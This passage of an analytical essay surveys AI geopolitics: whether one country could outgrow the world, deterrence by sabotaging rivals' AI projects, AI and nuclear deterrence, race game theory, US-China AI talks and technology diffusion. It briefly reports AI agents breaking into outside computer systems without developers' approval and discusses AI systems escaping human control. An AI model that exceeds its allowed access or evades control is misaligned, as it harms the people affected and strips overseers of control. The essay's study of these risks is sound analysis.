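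### The precedent for later breakaways

Members of a winning bloc might worry that a smaller bloc among them would later outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer an arrangement in which nobody outgrows the others.

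Davidson gives several reasons why this fear might not stop them. Some groups take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do. Members might use AI to make binding promises not to split. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold them together, and smaller groups might lack an equally strong reason to exclude the others. If the winner is one country, its government can prevent part of the economy from breaking away.

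He finds the points about ideology and government the most compelling. But the point about government doesn't help a bloc, which is the only kind of group with a majority of world output today. Its smaller members would have good reason to ask what happens to them after the common rival has fallen behind. A promise to share frontier AI might reassure them, but only if they could enforce it.

### Seizing unclaimed resources

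A country could also get ahead by taking things that nobody owns yet. Davidson mentions the high seas and patents, but by far the largest unclaimed resources are in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have vastly more energy than all the others together.

This doesn't automatically make an unequal world more unequal. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the solar system, especially if the others saw this coming and raced to claim their own shares. But even proportional claims could make an existing lead permanent. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because it is a few years ahead, and it takes 90% of the solar system's resources before its growth levels off. The others will eventually have equally good technology but far fewer resources to use it on. *How to make the future better*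 also warns that a temporary technological advantage could become a permanent material one.

For the race to be winner-takes-all, a small head start would have to give the first country a disproportionate share of the resources or let it keep others out. The essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that it could. It considers a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which would power the mining of asteroids for material to build more collectors. The essay draws on a 2013 plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which 99% of the material arrives during the last four years of a 31-year mining effort. Whoever reaches the end first would therefore briefly have several times as much energy as a rival close behind.

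The essay estimates that four years after the feedback begins, the first country's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area. If that country had started with $500 million, a rival starting at that point would need $40 billion to match it. A country could also place collectors closer to the Sun and shade its rivals' collectors. It might disguise the project as ordinary asteroid mining for a while, though the essay gives this only about a 20% chance of working.

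Readers of the essay raised a serious objection. Any country with self-replicating machines in space would probably also have them on Earth, and its rivals would be racing to build their own rather than waiting four years. Much of the necessary technology also doesn't exist yet, and a crash programme to develop it would be hard to hide. Davidson commented, though he was unsure, that there may be so much room for growth on Earth that one country would gain a decisive advantage before space mattered. Space therefore seems more important for making dominance last than for gaining it, unless the leading powers on Earth are still closely matched when large-scale construction in space begins.

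### Whether growth would accelerate enough

Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth anywhere near this much, as Davidson acknowledges. The dispute is partly about theory. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as 30% a year or more and argue that standard models predict it once AI can replace human labour. They write output as AK^β, where A is the level of technology and K is everything that investment can increase, which would then include workers. Growth accelerates if β plus a measure of the returns to research is above 1, even though new ideas get harder to find. The best estimate of those returns for the American economy is about 0.32, so β only has to exceed 0.68. Growth would therefore accelerate even if doubling all the machines and workers raised output by only slightly more than 60% at a fixed level of technology.

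Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth might not require any new technology. If an AI that could do an average worker's job cost about $15,000 to build, an economy that saved a fifth of its income could add workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. That figure assumes software as efficient as the human brain and excludes the cost of robot bodies. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

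The main theoretical case against such growth is that some tasks are weak links, which hold back the rest of production. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of these tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarizes his evidence. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Computing power per desk has grown about 100-million-fold since the early 1970s without changing that trend. Software is about 2% of the economy, so making it free would help only a little. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI that replaced all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise total output by just 19%.

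That last figure depends heavily on how easily plentiful inputs can replace scarce ones, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. In a simple weak-links model, making half of the inputs unlimited raises output by 19% if the elasticity is 0.2, but doubles it if the elasticity is 0.5. Both are one-off gains rather than explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, include the feedback from automation to research in their model. If AI continues the patterns of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. Their numbers are preliminary, and they relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in the past. Even so, the model shows that the two camps largely agree about a fully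 automated economy but disagree about how long it will take to automate the last tasks.

Surveyed economists are closer to Jones. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 of them, and the median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year. The economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and even in that scenario they expected growth of only 3.5% a year. They pointed out that businesses took decades to benefit from electricity and computers, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that ageing populations and trade wars will slow growth. Some added that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. They were far from certain about these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth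 in 2050 under the rapid scenario.

These forecasts would rule out Davidson's result. With a 14-year lead and 7% growth, a country that began with 60% of two countries' combined output would end up with about 72%, compared with about 98% at 30% growth. The survey ended in February 2026, so its 14% may already be out of date. But faster AI progress alone might not change the economists' minds about growth, because Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about how soon it would arrive.

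The strongest reason to doubt the forecasts is that past technologies always left people with essential work to do. If robots could do all of it, including building more robots, 150 years of steady growth would be a poor guide. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* estimates that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold before it hit hard limits, so physical resources wouldn't necessarily stop the acceleration early. But according to the same analysis, having people still do a quarter of tasks could prevent explosive growth if other tasks depended on that quarter. One country outgrowing the world is therefore mainly a possibility once robots can do most physical work, and AI that is superhuman only at desk work probably wouldn't be enough.

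### What a dominant country could demand

Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. A lead in AI wouldn't be enough by default, because companies would sell their products abroad. The United States isn't currently coordinated enough for such an effort, and excluding other democracies from trade would offend many Americans and make the country poorer at first than it could have been.

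He thinks that in the most likely version, the United States and its allies would extend today's controls on chip exports to AGI itself to outgrow authoritarian countries. A Chinese-led bloc could do the same. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try, with less concern for lost trade. Such policies would be fairly visible, because a government would have to block profitable sales of AI services, robots and factory equipment on a huge scale, so other countries might have some time to respond.

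If the effort succeeded, the leading country could get its way without governing other countries. In the worked example, the smaller economy's entire output is about 2% of the larger one's by year 9.9, and the larger economy adds that much in less than a day. A trade embargo by the smaller country would be barely noticeable, while one by the larger country would cut the smaller off from nearly everything invented in recent years.

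*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* gives examples of what a dominant AI power might want: another country's land, a military base or a natural resource. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks countries without economic leverage could do very little about such demands. The leader might also become a hegemon, insisting on limits to their AI projects while leaving them their own taxes, courts and elections. Countries with nuclear weapons could still refuse the most extreme demands, and a country that made something the leader couldn't replace would have some bargaining power. *How to make the future better* suggests that democracies other than the United States strengthen their position in the chip supply chain for this reason. They would have to use that position early, because a leader that had pulled far ahead could build its own replacement for what they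 supply.

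## The view that rival great powers will hold each other in check

A country that seemed about to dominate the world would frighten its rivals, and they might stop it before it succeeded. People who expect a lasting balance of power think that neither the United States nor China would let the other pull far ahead without responding. Each could build up its own AI, recruit allies, sabotage the other's projects or, if its survival were at stake, threaten nuclear retaliation. The world would then keep several independent powers, as it did during the Cold War, even if AI made some of them much richer than others.

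The fear that makes states balance against each other can also start wars. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote about this *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less secure. Suppose the United States trains a model to find flaws in the software that runs its power grid. The same model could find flaws in China's grid, so Chinese officials may prepare for an attack, and their preparations will worry Washington. The tension can keep growing even if neither side wants a war.

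The dilemma is most severe when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers on how such problems apply to AI. Sarah Kreps argues that AI is harder to judge than nuclear weapons. Outsiders can count missiles, but most progress in AI is in datasets, private code and computing clusters. A balance is stable only if states fear each other enough to block a bid for dominance, but not so much that they attack over an ordinary data centre.

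### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the best-known version of this view in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no great power could tolerate a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeded, and the system could threaten everyone if the rival lost control of it. Other states would therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before either happened, and a government that expected this would have little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

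Nuclear deterrence works by threatening terrible punishment after an attack. The threat of sabotage deters a state mainly by convincing it that its AI project would fail, so the sabotage has to be likely to work but doesn't have to cause terrible harm.

The possible attacks escalate in steps. A government would first spy on a rival's project. It could then sabotage the project secretly, perhaps through an insider who tampers with training data or a hacker who degrades the training run, so that the finished model performs poorly. The Stuxnet worm did something similar to Iran's nuclear facilities. Next would come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

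Proponents of this view believe that this kind of deterrence already exists, but that governments have to maintain it. They say rivals should make clear to each other the steps by which they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes. They also want rivals to agree not to fortify their AI projects. The precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

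Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. The second is that China would then carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months. The third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the first claim a 70% chance and each of the others 60%, assuming that the earlier ones hold, so the chance of all three is about 25%. The numbers are guesses, but they show how a prediction can be unlikely even when each step is more likely than not.

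A six-month delay would erase most of the average American lead, so China could nearly catch up if its own work continued undisturbed.

### Seeing, threatening and stopping a rival's project

A government can't stop a project that it hasn't noticed or doesn't understand. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to be fairly easy, because at most companies one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. Delaney also expects China to follow American work closely, but points out that many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Stealing a plan is also easier than predicting what an unprecedented technology will do. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to reduce the guesswork. AI systems might eventually inspect the code in a data centre and report only whether it was producing a dangerous new model, without revealing any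 secrets. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting system, which would be difficult for countries that don't trust each other's software.

Even with good information, a state would find it hard to decide when to attack a rival's AI project. No single moment makes such a project intolerable in the way that a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. The usual candidate is the point at which AI takes over AI research, but this is happening gradually at companies such as Anthropic, and nobody can say how much automation would justify bombing a data centre. The country in the lead could exploit this uncertainty by advancing in small steps.

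Delaney sets out two replies to this criticism in a review of the debate that draws partly on a response by Hendrycks and Khoja. One is that vague threats still deter. NATO countries haven't specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before they shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would. The other is that China would start low on the escalation ladder, with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show Washington where the limits were and leave time to negotiate. These replies are convincing for a sudden, conspicuous sprint to superintelligence, but less so for gradual progress, where each step looks much like the one the rival has just tolerated.

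The leader could also protect its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this impractical, because building underground would take three to five times as long, cost up to several hundred billion dollars and make cooling very difficult. Insiders and hackers could still get in. Critics answer that a country could spread training across many sites. Delaney gives the counterargument that computing power is currently very centralised, and that the rival might catch up while the leader built better defences. The saboteur could also claim to have hidden malicious code in the leader's models, which might make the leader afraid to use them for military purposes even if the claim were false.

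Another problem is that sabotage the victim doesn't recognise can delay a project but can't deter the next one. Training runs often go wrong by accident, so a hacker could sabotage one without revealing the attack, which would reduce the risk of retaliation. But a victim that blamed a software bug would fix it and carry on, without learning what its rival would tolerate.

The most serious criticism is that a Chinese missile strike on an American data centre could escalate. It would be an attack on a nuclear-armed country, and the same data centre might serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces, so the United States might read the strike as the start of a much larger war. China might therefore never carry out a strike, and American leaders might not believe a threat of one, especially as China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

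Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this danger by expanding the range of cyberattacks available, so that governments have alternatives to missiles. Rivals already routinely launch cyberattacks on each other, so the threat of cyber sabotage seems believable. The threat of missile strikes probably isn't, except from a government that thinks its survival is at stake. Cyber sabotage would harass a leading project but perhaps not stop it. Delaney adds that China might offer to limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown, which would let the United States slow down without appearing to surrender.

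This approach also conflicts with ordinary cybersecurity. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM should not want AI companies to have the strongest possible defences, since these would leave rivals with only the more violent options. Weaker defences would also make the models easier for others to steal.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

If sabotage failed, a country falling behind could still rely on nuclear weapons. They deter conquest as long as a country has a *second-strike capability*, meaning enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate. To dominate such a country safely, an attacker would have to prevent almost all of that retaliation.

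"Almost all" is a very high standard. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, ten would survive. If failures were independent, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each weapon to have a 90% chance of destroying all 200. Failures probably wouldn't be independent, because one mistaken assumption by the attacker could save dozens of weapons at once.

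Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways AI might help an attacker. One is that it could make the ocean "transparent" by combining faint signals to locate submarines that carry nuclear missiles. But light and radio waves don't travel far through seawater, so the attacker would still need vast numbers of sensors in the right places. It would also have to track every submarine on patrol at once, because a single American one can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each.

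Missile launchers on trucks are probably easier to find, since AI is good at searching satellite images. But a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and the truck may have moved by then, so finding it once isn't enough. The defender can also use tunnels, decoys and random routes.

An attacker might instead try to shoot down the weapons that survived. Better software could guide interceptors more accurately, but the attacker would still have to build large numbers of them, and the other side could add warheads and decoys. The American Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s failed to produce an impenetrable shield despite heavy spending. A huge economic lead would help more with this method than with the others, because the leading country could afford far more interceptors.

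The last possibility is to leave the weapons intact but prevent their launch. An AI system might hack the command network or deceive leaders about what was happening. Delaney answers that countries can keep their command systems physically separate from outside networks. British submarines also carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case a surprise attack destroys the government. Delaney also considers the use of tiny drones to block missile launchers with small explosions, but concludes that dozens of warheads might still get through.

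James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability, because it would provide neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared opponent nor a perfect defence. An attacker would have to combine several extremely complicated operations that it could never fully rehearse, while the defender could keep changing its arrangements. Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

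This is a strong argument for the early years of advanced AI, though nobody can rule out technologies that a superintelligence might invent later. Even now, nuclear deterrence wouldn't prevent every form of dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn nuclear deterrence, from "subnuclear dominance", which would leave it intact. A country with subnuclear dominance might disable a rival's power grid or destroy its conventional forces with drones. The rival would keep its nuclear weapons, but it couldn't easily threaten to use them over a trade dispute or a distant island, because carrying out the threat would bring about its own destruction. Nuclear weapons may therefore preserve several independent powers without making them equal, and only nine countries have them.

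### Racing and restraint as a game

Game theory can show why two countries might race even though both would prefer not to. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple model in which each of two countries either develops AGI at a normal pace or speeds up by neglecting safety. In the model, exactly one country reaches AGI first.

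Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. If both countries race or neither does, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 60. If only one races, it has a 75% chance of winning and can expect 80, while the other can expect 40. The risk of a catastrophe that hurts both countries would lower these values. For example, a 10% chance of a disaster that does 300 in harm to each would lower what each can expect by 30. The table shows what one country can expect in each case.

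| | No shared risk | Shared cost of 30 if anyone races | Shared cost of 30 for each country that races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| It holds back alone | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Both race | 60 | 30 | 0 |

Without the shared risk, racing gains a country 20 points whether the other holds back (80 rather than 60) or races (60 rather than 40). Racing is still the better choice for each country when the shared risk is small. With a risk that takes away 10 points, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both held back.

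Once the shared cost is above 20, a country does better to hold back if its rival does too. In the second column, restraint then brings 60 and racing brings 50. But if the rival is going to race, the disaster may happen anyway, and it is better to race too (30 against 10). With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only if there is more than a two-thirds chance that the rival will also hold back. Reliable inspections would be valuable because they could make each country more confident of the other's restraint, even though they wouldn't change any of the payoffs.

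In the third column, each racing country adds to the danger. Restraint is then better whatever the other country does, because even against a racer it brings 10 instead of 0. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a second reckless project makes disaster much more likely or the first has already created most of the risk. It also depends on the size of the prize. If coming first were worth 200, the shared cost would have to exceed 45 to make restraint worthwhile. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders might value victory so highly that they would accept a more than 10% risk of losing control. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

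*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a competition between the United States and China in which each can sabotage the other. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in the basic game the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. This is less reassuring than MAIM, in which the threat of sabotage is supposed to make most sabotage unnecessary.

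Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can also help two countries keep cooperating, if each threatens to race permanently once the other cheats. This works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, the threat deters less because there may be no future rounds in which to carry it out. An agreement would therefore be easier to sustain if the countries made it early.

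The second column of the table shows a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is the best outcome but each player needs assurance that the other will cooperate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that nuclear deterrence has the same structure when both sides can retaliate but neither can safely strike first. If AI made a first strike safe, that assurance would disappear.

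Researchers have modelled such races for about a decade. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams that can each save time by skimping on safety. More teams and greater hostility between them could make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, better information about everyone's capabilities could also do so, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risks. This suggests that publishing everyone's exact progress could backfire, though it doesn't count against inspections that confirm a rival is keeping a promise.

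Miles Brundage, writing in Kreps and colleagues, thinks companies were already neglecting safety in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if others did. Companies had once held models back for months before release, but were now giving outside testers days or weeks. More efficient testing explained some of the change, but Brundage argues that it wasn't the whole explanation, because companies weren't releasing models with fewer known problems.

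### The temptation to attack early

Kreps thinks the danger is greatest during the uncertain period before AGI, when each government knows that something important is coming but can't tell how close its rival is. Similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. A fast and reasonably open race would shorten this period. Governments could then use AGI to simulate how rivals would react to a blockade or sanctions, and might misjudge each other less often. But Brundage thinks the speed itself is the problem, because it encourages shortcuts and leaves governments no time to adapt.

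Part of the disagreement is about dates. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, in which case moving faster could remove many years of suspicion. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's timetable. With so little time left, moving faster would remove only a little uncertainty but could take away a large share of the remaining time for testing.

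Kreps's argument also depends more on openness than on speed, because it requires governments to be able to observe test results, computing power and other signs of progress. Kreps accepts that a state that reveals these may lose out to one that hides them. A closer race gives both sides more reason to hide them. The uncertainty would continue after AGI arrived, when governments would want to know how many copies a rival was running and what weapons those copies had designed.

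A country that expects to become much weaker may prefer to fight now. This is the logic of preventive war, and it is dangerous because it depends on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that a government's fear that its rival will soon be capable of a disarming strike can cause a war, even if such a strike is impossible.

The nuclear record is mildly reassuring for great powers. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, and it never attacked the Soviet one. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. These few cases suggest that great powers are more likely to use force against a weaker country's AI project than against each other's.

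Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack: make it likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the other side something better than war. The first can look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and the second works poorly against an attacker who can't be identified. Other RAND researchers also prefer to rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be able to withstand whatever rivals develop, without having to win the race or slow it down. A country that can survive surprises has less reason to attack early. Resilience also doesn't require a rival's agreement, although it would help little against a rival that was very far ahead.

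Formal arms control would be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. They instead propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify.

### Talks between the United States and China

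The United States and China now discuss AI regularly, partly through trade officials. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), they held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during a round of trade talks. At the end of Xi Jinping's subsequent visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a hotline for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for exchanges of views and a channel for incidents, but not for inspections or limits on development.

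A hotline could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. AI agents have already broken into outside computer systems without their developers' approval. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could warn Beijing before it mistook the accident for an attack. But a government behind a deliberate attack could make the same call, so the warning would be much more useful if the caller could also provide records of what the agents had done.

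Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the next day that the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

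The new understanding is very loose. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer who approves hundreds of machine-selected targets without time to check them might satisfy the rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

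Meanwhile, the AI race between the two countries continues. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Beijing objected to the American rule on rented chips, which was issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent maintained that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump had earlier told American companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

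Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their public agreements so far cover accidents and military decisions, but not how far either country may go towards superintelligence before the other treats it as a threat. That is the most important question for them to settle if deterrence by sabotage is to work.

### Dangers that a stable balance would leave in place

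Deterrence works on governments because they have cities and citizens to lose. It wouldn't work in the same way on an AI system that had escaped human control, and every major power in a balanced world would be running systems that might escape. Sabotage might stop the most reckless projects, but many less reckless projects could still produce unsafe systems. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) treat stability among states as only one of two requirements for a good future. The other is a society in which people live alongside AI and still have meaningful control over their own lives.

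Terrorists are also hard to deter. Fearon thinks the main threat from AGI is that it could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or run campaigns that turn a society against itself. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore add a separate programme to keep dangerous capabilities away from such groups. It includes tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft and building safeguards into AI services. Rival powers could cooperate on much of this programme because terrorism threatens all of them.

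A balance between great powers might do little for other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war during the Cold War, but millions of people died in wars where one or both of them fought or armed a side, including those in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. A balance in AI could likewise protect the leading states from each other while they competed over other countries.

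Finally, a balance that holds in most years may still fail within decades. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 39%. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will give rivals a reason to accept inspections, so that each side can develop more capable AI slowly and without fear of sabotage. Delaney warns that without reliable verification, each side would have a reason to break out of the standoff secretly before the other did.

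## The view that the gains will spread from country to country

Several great powers could remain after advanced AI arrives, even without sabotage, because inventing it first might not matter much. Some scholars think a new technology makes a country richer and stronger only when its firms, hospitals, schools and armed forces change how they work, which usually takes decades. A rival that gets the technology later but adopts it faster can then overtake the inventor.

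Suppose country A gets a new technology first and adopts it at a steady pace over 20 years. Country B gets it two years later but takes only 10 years to adopt it. B catches up at the end of year 4, when both have reached 20% adoption. By the end of year 12, B has fully adopted it and A has reached 60%.

### Ding's theory of technology and power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses across most of the economy and lead to many further inventions. Ding thinks the larger gains from these technologies come later, when ordinary industries adopt them. Historians have often instead explained the rise of great powers by their control of a new industry, such as textiles or chemicals.

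The main constraint in this theory is skills. A country needs many competent engineers who can adapt the technology to particular workplaces, and schools and training systems to produce them. In the First Industrial Revolution, British mechanics' institutes helped train such people through evening lectures. Germany later had the more celebrated chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries and became more productive.

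*Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of the book in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, draws the lesson that no single country can monopolise a technology like AI. It argues that governments should therefore put less effort into guarding inventions and more into helping the whole economy use them.

### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

Japan is a good test of the theory because it led the industries that were supposed to matter. By the late 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and made most of the world's memory chips, and many people expected Japan to become the leading economic power. Its income per person peaked at around 85% of the American level in the early 1990s, then fell further behind.

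Ding's explanation is that computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy than through Japan's. Japan's service industries never used computers enough to raise productivity much, while American universities had built up computer science degrees that trained software engineers for firms of all kinds.

The gains took a long time to appear. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, American productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year from 1987 to 1995. The boom came in the next five years, when output grew by about 5% a year instead of the usual 3%.

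There are other explanations for Japan's decline. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a debate between Ding and other scholars about his book, David Kang argues that Japan had too few people to match the United States and then failed to reform its economy, which grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding replies that Japan was a real challenger, whose total output reached 71% of America's. The strong yen of the time probably raised that figure a lot. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so at 85% of American income per person its economy would have been only about 43% as large. Japan also suffered a crash in property and share prices around 1990, which weakened its banks for years. The case is good evidence that dominating an exciting industry isn't enough, but weaker evidence that slow computerisation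 held Japan back.

Daniel Drezner adds that the theory is hard to use in advance, because people may recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. This is less of a problem for AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI already has all the usual features of a general-purpose technology.

Ding expects the United States to adopt AI more successfully than China. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* summarises his finding that China is much weaker at spreading technology than most accounts suggest. On this theory, China's growing share of elite AI researchers matters less than its supply of ordinary engineers who can make AI work in a factory or a clinic. But CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) quotes the researcher Ruby Scanlon as saying that the Chinese government was "really pushing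 this diffusion agenda".

### Why AI adoption might be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI normal because they expect it to change society through the same slow stages as earlier technologies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term doesn't imply small effects.

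Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with legal research. A new language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the paper, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and a later stage when people and organisations adapt to the technology.

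Each stage can cause delays. A model may do well on tests but be too unreliable for a product, like a legal tool that is usually right but occasionally invents a case. Mistakes in medicine are more serious. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Organisations also have to change. Early factory owners gained little from replacing a central steam engine with one large electric motor. The big improvements came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

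*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using AI by late 2024, a faster uptake than personal computers or the internet had at a similar stage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, however, that most people used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

AI models have improved enormously since then, but this doesn't refute an argument about the later stages. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens raises a better objection, pointing out that AI's effects can arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. The slow adoption of a chatbot that needs constant supervision may be a poor guide to how quickly people will adopt a system that can do a whole job alone. Adoption has already been very fast inside AI companies, where the users are experts and computers can check much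 of the work.

### Turning AGI into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asks what would happen if the United States or China built AGI. Stokes argues that AGI wouldn't automatically make either country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, influence and military strength. He identifies five mechanisms through which this could succeed or fail, and the table illustrates each one.

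| Mechanism | How a country could gain | How it could lose or gain little |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth and greater productive capacity | AI workers design products and run factories | Power, materials or customers run short |
| Influence over the world's information | Foreigners get their news and advice from its AI systems | Foreign governments ban the systems or people stop trusting them |
| New military capabilities | AI finds flaws in enemy software or directs large numbers of drones | The armed forces can't buy enough equipment or don't trust the AI in battle |
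| Misaligned AI or loss of control | A rival's accident weakens the rival | Its own systems damage its economy or attack others |
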